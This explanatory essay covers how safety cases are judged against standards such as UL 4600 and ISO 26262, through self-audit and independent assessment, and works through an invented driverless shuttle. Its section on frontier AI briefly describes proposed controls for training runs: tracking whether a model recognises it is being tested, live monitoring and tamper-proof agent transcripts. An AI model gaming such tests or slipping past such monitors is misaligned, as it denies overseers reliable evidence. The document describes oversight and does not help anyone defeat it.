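# How a safety case is judged against a standard by self-audit and independent assessment

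## Safety cases, standards and what conformance means

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer usually writes one before a big decision, such as whether to open a railway line or put a driverless vehicle on the road. Someone else then reviews it, and it goes to the decision-maker. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Safety in those industries once meant following fixed product-design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that such rules made developers think through the safety of a whole system. Defence, aerospace and driverless vehicles adopted the method later, and AI developers have recently shown interest. There is little hard evidence that safety cases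 work. Most practitioners believe they do, but critics argue that they give false assurance because an adequate case is very difficult to write and review.

Many industries also have standards for safety cases, such as UL 4600 for driverless vehicles. These standards list what a case must contain or what its developer must do while producing it, and a case conforms when it meets those requirements. Conformance is easier to establish than safety, so it is tempting to assume a system is safe because its case conforms.

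### A small safety case

In an invented example of a safety case, a university wants a driverless shuttle to run on a fixed 2.4-kilometre loop through its campus. The developer's top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the loop, in daylight, at up to 18 kilometres an hour, with no driver on board. Nobody can test this claim directly, so the developer supports it with three smaller claims and states what evidence it plans to supply for each.

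| Sub-claim | Evidence the developer means to supply |
|---|---|
| A. The shuttle detects people and vehicles in its path and stops before it reaches them. | Track tests of detection and braking; simulations; logs of trips with a safety driver |
| B. When a part fails, the shuttle brings itself to a safe stop. | Failure analysis; tests in which engineers disable parts one at a time |
| C. The shuttle runs only on the loop, and only in conditions for which A and B hold. | Design records for the software limits; weather rules for the control room; staff training records |

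The sub-claims support the top claim through an argument about how a shuttle can hurt people. It can hit someone while everything on board works, because something on board has failed, or because an operator sent it out in conditions it was never fit for. If that list is complete, A, B and C together make the top claim believable. A and B alone do not, however good the braking tests are, because both might hold on a clear day and fail in fog.

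The argument structure of a safety case consists of its claims and the reasoning that links them. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing this structure from the full safety case, which also includes the test reports and other documents. They find that makers of automated vehicles often publish safety reports in which the argument is only implied. By contrast, the driverless-vehicle company Aurora published an argument structure but included no evidence for its claims.

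*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, borrows two terms from logic. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Before the developer has supplied any evidence, the shuttle's case may be valid, but nobody can call it sound. Most safety cases are not strictly valid, because their inferences are mostly inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion only probable. A reader who accepts A, B and C has good reason to believe the top claim, but may still find a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or an item of evidence.

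### How the two notations draw it

Engineers commonly draw such arguments in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines it. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The arrows may not form loops, so no goal can support itself. For the invented shuttle, the top of the diagram would have four rectangles, a parallelogram for the reasoning about how shuttles hurt people, and context boxes for the loop, the daylight and the speed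 limit. Circles at the bottom would refer to the test reports and records.

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) has fewer parts. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by Adelard, which developed the notation, lists three: a claim that somebody can judge true or false, an argument that describes how the claim is supported, and an evidence node that usually summarises a report and links to it. Context goes into the text of the claim. The argument node is optional if the intended readers already understand the approach, and GSN likewise lets an author connect two goals without a strategy between them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the argument as what connects evidence to the claim it is meant to satisfy, so leaving out the node is convenient for the people who wrote the case but forces an outsider to guess at the connection.

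SCSC's notation standard states that presenting an argument as a GSN diagram does not establish that it is true, but does help readers see what to challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares safety cases for advanced AI with older practice in safety engineering, criticises some of the AI work for handling the notation poorly and missing the notation's purpose, which is to explain and justify claims from evidence.

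### Doing, documenting and arguing

The university and the shuttle's developer have agreed to judge the case against a standard, also invented, of 40 requirements. Of these, 28 are mandatory. The developer may set aside any of the other 12 if it writes down a reason. Sorted by what they demand, the 40 fall into three kinds:

- 14 tell the developer to do something, for instance to hold a hazard workshop with the people who will run the shuttle.
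- 11 tell it to produce a document, for instance a hazard log with an owner and a date for every entry.
- 15 tell it to argue a point, for instance that the braking tests represent the conditions on the loop.

Real standards mix these in different proportions. According to SCSC, the railway signalling standard EN 50129 requires a safety case to have six parts, one of which has six sections. Under ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, the developer compiles the products of its development work into an argument for safety. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022) sets requirements for the structure and terminology of assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases.

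Someone can check that the shuttle's hazard workshop took place by asking for the minutes and the attendance list, and can check the log by looking for blank fields. These checks involve some judgement, since people can hold a workshop badly, but they have a definite answer. An argument is harder to check. Confirming that the case contains a passage headed "Why the braking tests represent the loop" reveals almost nothing, because the developer has met the requirement only if the passage is persuasive. To judge that, a competent reader has to think about road surfaces, slopes and weather, and another competent reader may disagree.

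The meaning of conformance is uncertain partly because of how people write standards. *Arguing Conformance* (Graydon, Habli and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons: somebody has to interpret the requirements for the application at hand, standards can deliberately leave options open, and some standards state only high-level principles without prescribing a means. SCSC's guidance adds that a developer can meet the letter of a requirement but miss its intent, and that somebody can apply a standard outside its field. Graydon and colleagues imagine an airliner that reuses an operating system written for cars. The properties that made it safe enough in a car may or may not be the ones that matter in the air, so somebody has to make the case again for the airliner.

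One remedy is for the developer to write down how it interprets the standard. SCSC recommends a separate conformance argument, organized first by the standard's requirements, whereas the risk argument is organized by the ways harm could occur. Under the requirement on braking tests, the shuttle's developer would state how it interprets "the conditions on the loop" and what the tests must therefore show. A reviewer can then dispute the interpretation as well as the test results.

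A more drastic remedy is to turn the requirement into a number, such as "stops within eight metres on dry asphalt", which anyone can verify with a tape measure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to a roughly similar proposal for AI, arguing that safety cases are dynamic documents, not templates for rules. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, which makes it even harder to choose the right number in advance. The objection also has force for the shuttle, because whoever writes "dry asphalt" into the rule has already decided which conditions count.

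### Conformance, compliance and safety

SCSC's guidance defines conformance as voluntary adherence to a standard and compliance as forced adherence to a law or regulation, but then uses "conformance" for both. Loba and colleagues prefer to keep the terms separate, since legal requirements are mandatory, while a developer aiming at conformance must first work out which standards are relevant. They grant that a regulation may make adherence to a voluntary standard compulsory. No law requires the shuttle to meet its invented standard, so its developer is aiming at conformance. If a transport ministry wrote the standard into its licensing rules, the shuttle's safety would not change, but meeting the same 40 requirements would become a matter of compliance.

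A case can conform fully and still be wrong about safety. Suppose the shuttle's developer holds the workshop, completes the log, and argues that its braking tests represent the loop because its engineers ran them on the same asphalt and slopes, wet and dry. At 18 kilometres an hour, the shuttle covers 5 metres a second. If it takes 0.4 seconds to react, it travels 2 metres before the brakes engage. If it then slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to stop. It therefore stops after 7 metres, 3 metres short of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead.

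In November a row of trees drops wet leaves on one bend, where the shuttle can brake at only half that deceleration. The braking distance doubles to 10 metres, which brings the total to 12, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. Nobody at the workshop had thought of leaves. Claim A is false, even though the developer has met all 40 requirements and every reviewer found the argument about the tests reasonable.

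All of this could happen with everyone acting in good faith. The standard required the developer to look for hazards, which presumably made it less likely to miss one, but no standard can guarantee that a developer will find them all. According to SCSC's guidance, conformance is often a necessary part of an assurance case but is never enough by itself to make the case compelling.

Standards also have gaps. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly reconstructed the argument by which meeting the Common Criteria, a standard for judging software security, would show that a product is secure. They found 121 issues in that argument, from vague wording to a failure to require evidence that would have raised confidence substantially. This count covers weak points in the use of one standard and doesn't measure how many evaluated products were insecure.

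Buhl and colleagues apply the distinction to AI developers. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for assessing and limiting the risks of their systems. A safety case based on such a framework must show that the developer followed it for a particular system and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why the developer set its thresholds where it did.

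A safe system can also have a safety case that does not conform. If the standard requires a hazard workshop and the shuttle's developer never held one, the case does not conform, even if the shuttle would never hurt anyone.

### Audit and assessment

An auditor checks whether people did what a plan or a standard prescribed, while an assessor judges whether the result is good enough. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from a group under four British professional bodies, defines independent safety assessment as a judgement that the safety requirements are appropriate and adequate for the planned use, and that the system satisfies them. The assessor must be separate from those who design, develop or operate the system. In the guidance, auditing is one way to gather evidence for the judgement, along with document review and further analysis.

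The leaves matter to the first part of that judgement. An auditor takes the requirements and the test plan as given. An audit of the shuttle's braking tests would find no fault, because the engineers followed the plan, the dates match and the report is signed. An assessor can also ask whether the plan covered the right surfaces. One who walked the loop in November probably would ask, but one who visited in June might not, so an assessment doesn't guarantee that the omission is found either.

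Actual usage is looser than these definitions. The ISA Working Group notes that a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, recommends an "Independent Safety Audit" role that includes assessment, so the job title on a report doesn't reliably show whether its writer audited or assessed. Requirements to argue a point make the distinction even less clear, because the person checking has to assess whether the argument is good before recording the requirement as met. For the invented shuttle, an audit could settle most questions about the 25 requirements for activities and documents. The remaining 15 require judgement, and the developer is normally the first to judge them.

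## How standards divide the judgement between developer and assessor

After a developer has judged its own arguments, someone has to decide how much of that work an independent assessor should repeat. The committee behind UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, changed its answer between 2020 and 2022. Older standards for cars, industrial equipment and defence split the work differently again. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, have also started to write safety cases, but they have much less to judge them against.

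### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 grew out of a meeting in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards organisation, published the first edition in April 2020. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the technical work, told Mobility Engineering Technology (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). The standard does not specify which sensors a vehicle needs or which tests it must pass.

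Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the case must contain. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes these chapters as lists of numbered clauses, with more detailed phrases called prompt elements under them. Every prompt element is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall. The first four grades show how strongly the developer is expected to address the element, and a pitfall marks a known mistake to avoid.

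Clause 14.6.2, for example, requires the developer to reduce the risks from software updates. Its prompt 14.6.2.2 requires the developer to consider whether an update affects the safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is false. Prompt 5.6.1.3 highly recommends, but does not require, that the developer use metrics to evaluate its safety culture.

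Checking a requirement for indicators takes some judgement. UL 4600 does not let a developer rely only on lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened. For the invented shuttle, the number of collisions would be a lagging indicator and the number of unexpected emergency stops a leading one. Anyone can see whether the shuttle's case includes a leading indicator, but whether its leading indicators will give enough warning is a matter of judgement. Ratiu and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this in advance, and that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. They suggest a second layer of monitoring that raises an alarm if a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator has tripped. This would reveal a poor set of indicators, though only after the loss.

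Most of the first edition's 281 pages list things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to the difficulty of detecting black tyre treads on a newly paved black road. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that developers only have to do "the stuff that matters", but they must still consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable, according to the scope of the third edition (UL, 2023). The vehicle need not deliver full service in every situation listed. Developers will often make the risk acceptable by narrowing the operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which the vehicle may run.

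The developer then has to justify that narrowing. A developer that rules out snow still has to deal with unforecast snow that starts mid-trip. It might argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and produce evidence that this will happen rarely enough at the chosen location for the extra risk to be acceptable. The invented shuttle's claim C keeps it off the loop in fog, so its case would need a similar argument about fog that forms when the shuttle is halfway round.

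Some safety questions fall outside the standard, and an important one is whether people can supervise the vehicle effectively. Suppose a vehicle is designed to give a human driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. The standard covers a handover with less warning than that, but not whether ten seconds is enough, so a safety case can conform without anyone having judged whether the driver has enough time.

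UL 4600 also doesn't set how safe a vehicle has to be. UL (2020) stated when announcing the first edition that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable levels of risk. Assessments under that edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), concentrate on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. Roughly, a case is well formed if its claims, arguments and evidence connect properly, and complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. The standard requires a few specific products, such as a hazard log, but allows any reasonable method of making them. The third edition describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for a reasonably complete and well-formed case, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of prompts.

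The standard left out a pass mark because in 2020 the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, and any number would have been close to a guess. UL also treats the level of risk that society should accept as a legal and policy question.

The drawback is that the developer sets its own target. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. In principle, two developers could set very different limits on how often their vehicles may injure someone, and both could conform if each argued well for its limit. Someone therefore has to judge whether each developer's argument is good enough.

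### Form and substance

Under the 2020 edition of ANSI/UL 4600, the developer mainly judged the technical substance of the safety case. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which he updated in September 2021, explains that experts on the development team make the substantive technical assessment, while the independent assessor primarily audits the safety case for completeness and traceability. A safety case is traceable if a reader can follow each requirement to the claim that answers it, and from there to the evidence.

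For the invented shuttle's claim B, about stopping safely when a part fails, the developer plans to supply a failure analysis and tests that disable parts one at a time. An assessor who audits only completeness and traceability would check that both exist and that claim B refers to them, and would find nothing wrong. If the assessor examined the substance, they might notice that the two brake controllers sit side by side under the same floor panel, where one leak could knock out both, and that the planned tests would never disable both at once.

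The 2020 division has advantages that this example doesn't show. The developer's engineers know the brake controllers better than any outside assessor does, and outsiders with relevant experience must have been scarce when no company had yet deployed a driverless vehicle for the mass market. Questions of completeness and traceability also have more definite answers, so two auditors with the same documents should mostly agree. But the people who judge the argument are the ones who wrote it, or their colleagues. They probably share its assumptions, and they may have a launch date to meet.

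UL published the second edition on 15 March 2022. The changes listed in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) include revised requirements on assessment and the renaming of "self-audit" to "self-assessment". According to Koopman's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, the development team still creates and vets its own safety case. An independent organisation then examines both the form and the technical substance of the case. This organisation may belong to the same company if it stands at arm's length. Koopman describes this as compatible with the earlier approach, except that the independent assessor has "a more substantive role".

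The developer's experts still have to judge the substance, and a second group now judges it too. This costs more, makes disputes more likely and requires an assessor who understands brake controllers as well as documents.

Even so, the 2022 division seems better for a standard without a pass mark. An assessor confined to form could confirm that the shuttle's developer had chosen a limit on injuries, argued for it and supplied evidence, but only an assessor who judges substance is allowed to object that the argument for such a lax limit is weak. This advantage depends on the assessor's competence, because someone who cannot follow the failure analysis will end up checking only its form, whatever the standard prescribes.

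The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added driverless lorries. Conformance still depends on both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Koopman had predicted in his FAQ that the standard would be updated every year or two, but no later edition seems to have followed. The American National Standards Institute's online shop lists UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition.

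### How older standards split the work

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in their electrical and electronic systems. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) says that ISO 26262 requires a safety case, whereas UL 4600 prescribes what a safety case contains. Part 2 of ISO 26262 explicitly provides for a confirmation review, a functional safety audit and a functional safety assessment in addition to the developer's own verification.

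IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics from which ISO 26262 is derived, covers assessment in clause 8 of its first part. UK Defence Standard 00-56 applies to equipment that contractors supply to the Ministry of Defence.

| Scheme | What the judge examines | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, 2020 edition | Technical substance of the safety case | The developer's own experts | Before deployment |
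| UL 4600, 2020 edition | Mainly completeness and traceability | An independent assessor | Before deployment |
| UL 4600, 2022 edition onwards | Form and technical substance | The development team, then an independent assessor | Before deployment |
| ISO 26262-2, confirmation review | Whether key documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety case, are convincing | Someone other than their authors | Before release for production |
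| ISO 26262-2, functional safety audit | Whether the project carried out the safety processes it needed | An independent auditor | During development |
| ISO 26262-2, functional safety assessment | Whether the system achieves functional safety | An independent assessor | From development up to release for production |
| IEC 61508-1, clause 8 | Whether the system achieves functional safety, across all phases of its life | One or more independent assessors | After one or several phases, and always before the hazards are present |
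| Defence Standard 00-56 | Whether the contractor's safety case shows that the equipment is safe enough for its use | The ministry, often with an independent safety auditor | As the project proceeds |

Both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 demand more independence from the assessor as the possible harm grows.

On the invented shuttle, an ISO 26262 auditor would check whether the developer had held the hazard workshop it planned. A confirmation reviewer would read the resulting hazard analysis and judge whether it was convincing. The functional safety assessor would judge whether, overall, faults in the electronics still posed an unreasonable risk. Under the 2020 edition of UL 4600, no independent person was mainly responsible for that last kind of judgement, so the 2022 edition brought the standard closer to older practice.

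All of these people could do their work well and still miss the hazard of wet leaves on the bend, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and the brakes there work as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions. Koopman's FAQ describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over such standards. A developer can count conformance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 towards its UL 4600 safety case, but must still argue that the two together leave no hazard uncovered.

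IEC 61508 doesn't explicitly require a safety case. Its assessor forms a judgement from the plans, analyses and records of each phase, so there may be no single argument to dispute. But the assessor can start early. If someone had reviewed the shuttle's layout before it was built, the developer could have moved a brake controller just by changing a drawing.

UL 4600 took its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Under the defence standard, the Ministry of Defence is the customer, its own people will use the equipment, and it can reject a case that doesn't persuade it. A company that builds and operates driverless taxis has no such customer, and its passengers won't read the failure analysis. UL 4600 therefore depends more heavily on the independent assessor to challenge the company's case.

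### Yardsticks for frontier AI

No published standard appears to list what a safety case for a frontier AI model must address, as UL 4600 does for driverless vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) names UL 4600, the German VDE-AR-E 2842-61 and ISO/PAS 8800, then still a proposed standard for AI in road vehicles, as standards that consider assurance cases. It contrasts them with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a draft technical report on AI in safety functions that was heading towards a rule-based approach. A general-purpose model has no single fixed use or environment, so much of what these documents say about a stated use and environment is hard to apply to it.

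ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, is probably the easiest standard to check. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for assessing AI that controls physical systems, turns it into 159 audit questions, one for each obligation that an assessor can check separately. The assessor records the evidence, how far it satisfies the requirement and how serious a shortfall would be, and fixed rules then determine the result. The same entries always produce the same result, but *CEDAR-42001* acknowledges that independent assessors may still disagree. It also separates the conformity result from its diagnosis of how much assurance the evidence provides, which is sensible because a company could answer all 159 questions well and still have no argument that a particular model is safe.

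Company frameworks address the subject more directly, but they are harder for a developer to fail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds only define which harms the framework covers, and nobody can measure before release whether a model will cause them.

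In 2025, Anthropic's policy came closer to requiring a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Like 15 of the shuttle's 40 requirements, this commitment requires the developer to argue a point, so an outsider cannot check it without judging the argument.

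The judges in these frameworks mostly work inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists several governance councils at Google DeepMind and, at OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group that reports to the leadership and a board committee. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment but only expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. A company can hardly fail to conform to an intention to explore something. A developer that follows its own framework has also written the whole standard, including the definition of "safe", which UL 4600 lets developers set too.

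Some of these commitments now overlap with law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models OpenAI has released externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight.

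The EU code is voluntary, but it comes closest to stating requirements that someone outside the company can check. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before the model goes on the market. The office can confirm from its records whether it has received a report. The report must also justify the developer's decision that the remaining risks are acceptable, and the office has to judge that justification as an assessor would judge the shuttle's braking argument. The office is at least outside the company, somewhat as the Ministry of Defence is outside its contractors.

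In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The post offers initial guidelines for what such cases should include, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

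A reviewer could give a definite answer on whether a developer meets several of the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that developers should store transcripts of what AI agents did in a form nobody can alter. A reviewer with access to the systems could check both. Under the guidelines, training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, which a reviewer could test by leaving an alert unanswered.

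Other guidelines need a judgement about how much is enough. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block the run, so a reviewer has to judge whether the thresholds are set correctly. Live monitoring should have high recall, meaning it should miss few harmful actions, and people can disagree about how few. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a safety case that followed all of them would still not support the decision to release the model.

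OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review the safety case and that each be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run, such as the head of research, would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The head of safety's veto could be an effective check, since one person's doubts are enough to stop the run. But a research head who answers for the run is not independent of it, so that part of the review is a self-audit by UL 4600's criteria.

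By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations and a board committee may oversee them, but neither is required to. OpenAI takes a firmer position on internet access during training, and considers it responsible to train frontier models only without a live connection. An assessor could verify that there was no connection without deciding whether the model is safe.

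A shared standard may be coming. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

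## How a developer audits its own safety case

A self-audit is the developer's check of its safety case against a standard. The developer produces a table showing where the case addresses each requirement, and a list of findings, which are defects or open questions graded by seriousness. It does this before an independent assessor arrives because gaps take less work to fix early, and because an assessor who has to hunt for the answers has less time to judge them.

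### Fixing what the audit covers

The auditor first records which versions of the system, the safety case and the standard the audit covers. For the invented campus shuttle, these are version 3.2 of the software, version 0.8 of the safety case and the first edition of the standard, all as they stood on 1 July. The university will decide on 1 October whether to let passengers on board. If the developer skipped this step, part of its table might rest on braking tests of software the shuttle no longer runs, and a reader would have no way to tell.

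A team can easily audit against the wrong edition of the standard. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) is free to read and nearly identical to the first edition, but a team that uses it could miss a small change made later. The second edition differs more, and UL lists revised requirements on hazard logs, sensors, object tracking and safe entry to and exit from the vehicle. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer may use an older edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance, so the claim should name the edition.

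Some systems change during an audit. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on language models owned by another company, which may update them without notice. The developer of such an application cannot freeze the configuration it audited, but it can record the date and any version number the supplier gives, and reopen the affected parts of the table when it learns of an update. Lee and colleagues propose software that would revise the safety case after each round of design or testing and keep the risks, controls and test results linked.

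The auditor then lists every requirement, including those that look irrelevant, because a requirement left off the list can't be marked as a gap. One clause may need several rows. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a clause in the voting draft of *UL 4600* on whether a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough. The developer must supply at least two figures: how often the vehicle misses objects that are there, and how often it detects objects that are not. With only one row for perception, the auditor might tick it after seeing just the first figure. Both matter for the shuttle, since missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision, and detecting one who isn't there can trigger an emergency stop that throws passengers out of their seats.

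The shuttle's developer has agreed on one standard with the university, but most developers must decide which standards to list. Loba and colleagues note that nobody has settled which standards apply to automated vehicles, and that new and sometimes competing documents appear often. They want developers to record why they chose the standards they list.

### Building the trace table

For each requirement, the auditor records the claim that answers it, the evidence for that claim, and whether the evidence exists yet. The result is a trace table. These are five of the 40 rows in the invented shuttle's table:

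| No. | Requirement | Claim | Evidence or reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hold a hazard workshop with the people who will run the shuttle | C1. Control-room staff helped to identify the conditions in which A and B hold | Minutes and attendance list, 12 March | Existing evidence |
| 11 | Argue that the braking tests represent the conditions on the loop | A3. The test track matches the loop in asphalt, slope and wetness | Braking report, pages 14–22; survey of the loop, 9 June | Existing evidence |
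| 19 | Show that the shuttle stops safely after any single part fails | B2. No single failed part prevents a safe stop | Tests that disable parts one at a time, due 10 September | Planned evidence |
| 27 | Give an on-board driver enough warning before handing over control | None | The shuttle carries no driver in passenger service | Not applicable |
| 33 | Argue that passengers can get on and off safely | None | None; head of operations to resolve by 31 August | Gap |

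Across the table, 34 requirements trace to a claim, 4 are not applicable and 2 have no claim. Twenty-four of the 34 rest on existing evidence and 10 on planned evidence.

*Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, describes how developers can use a structured argument to work out which items of evidence they need, and how reviewers can use it to judge whether the set is complete. This table can be used in the same ways.

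The empty cell in row 33 shows that the audit can find gaps in the argument itself. The shuttle's argument lists three ways the vehicle can hit someone, but a door that closes on a passenger's arm while the shuttle is stationary fits none of them. The developer probably needs a fourth sub-claim alongside A, B and C.

Row 11, by contrast, looks finished, but the developer surveyed the loop in June, when the leaves were still on the trees. An auditor can see from the row that claim A3 has evidence, but judging whether that evidence is good enough requires a review of the argument.

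Filling in the evidence column can take longer than any other part of the audit. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, found that companies mostly handle security evidence team by team, without a company-wide system, and that their difficulties are more organisational than technical. An auditor in such a company may spend much longer finding out who has a report than reading it.

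The evidence may also fail to address the claim it is meant to support. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) follows an online programming course whose developers ran their usual tests of whether each function worked. The results fell far short of supporting their claims about dependability. This is a good reason to draw up the table before testing starts, when the developer can still change the tests.

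### Requirements without a claim

When a requirement has no claim, it may not apply, the developer may have decided against following it, or nobody may have dealt with it yet. The table should show which. Koopman's FAQ confirms that developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. UL 4600 also highly recommends some practices without making them mandatory. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of adding up the vehicle's individual risks to get a total. A developer that only considers its risks one at a time cannot mark this "not applicable", because its vehicle has risks to add up, so it has to explain why it did not add them.

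An auditor can easily confuse a requirement that does not apply with one that lacks information. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2024) is a manual for auditing how organisations manage safety, and much of its procedure would also suit a safety case. Its auditors rate each requirement from 1 to 4 or give it a grey "N/A" grade, which can mean either "not applicable" or "no information yet available". When a requirement does not apply, they reduce the maximum possible score. If they also did this when information was missing, an organisation's percentage could rise because nobody had checked the requirement.

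The invented shuttle's developer could gain from the same confusion. With 4 requirements not applicable, 36 remain, and the developer has claims for 34 of them, or 94 per cent. If it relabelled the 2 gaps as not applicable, its score would rise to 34 out of 34, or 100 per cent, without any work to close them.

A written reason makes this harder, provided it is specific enough for someone to disprove. For requirement 27, the developer first wrote "no driver on board". A colleague pointed out that the test trips do have a safety driver, so the developer narrowed the reason to passenger service, which is all the top claim covers. Another of the four entries, on night driving, depends on claim C, that the shuttle stays off the loop after dark, so the developer noted that any change to C reopens the entry. All four entries come from the 12 requirements the standard allows the developer to set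 aside.

Both gaps concern mandatory requirements, so the case does not conform until the developer closes them, however high the percentage. One is the missing claim about getting on and off the shuttle. The other concerns requirement 38, which requires the developer to explain how it will check software updates once the shuttle is in service. The lead software engineer has until 15 September to close this second gap.

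Each gap needs an owner with the authority and budget to fix it, and a deadline early enough to affect the decision. Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, the audited organisation writes an action plan and the lead auditor checks that it covers the findings. The auditor usually returns six to nine months later to check whether the work is done. The shuttle's developer has only three months before the university decides, so its auditor checks each gap on its due date.

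### Having someone else check the rows

Someone other than the author of each part then checks the table. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes between assurance by the people who do the work, by specialists outside their chain of command, and by people outside the organisation. A self-audit can use the first two. In a small company, the best option may be for the brake engineer and the control-room manager to check each other's rows.

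The checker has to read the evidence, since they can learn little about a report's findings from its title. Under the ministry's manual, auditors accept only information they can verify, and they visit sites to see whether people follow the documented arrangements. They sample the evidence because reading all of it would take too long. With 40 requirements, though, a checker can reasonably look at every row.

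This check changed the shuttle's results. In the first draft, 28 claims rested on existing evidence and 6 on planned evidence. A single 60-page safety plan supported 11 of the 28, and none of the table rows for those 11 claims gave a page number. When the checker asked for the pages, 4 of the rows cited passages about tests that the team still intended to run. Moving those 4 claims to planned evidence gave the final figures of 24 and 10. The error was unintentional, since the plan existed and covered the right subjects, but whoever filled in the table had been in a hurry.

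### A trace table or a written argument

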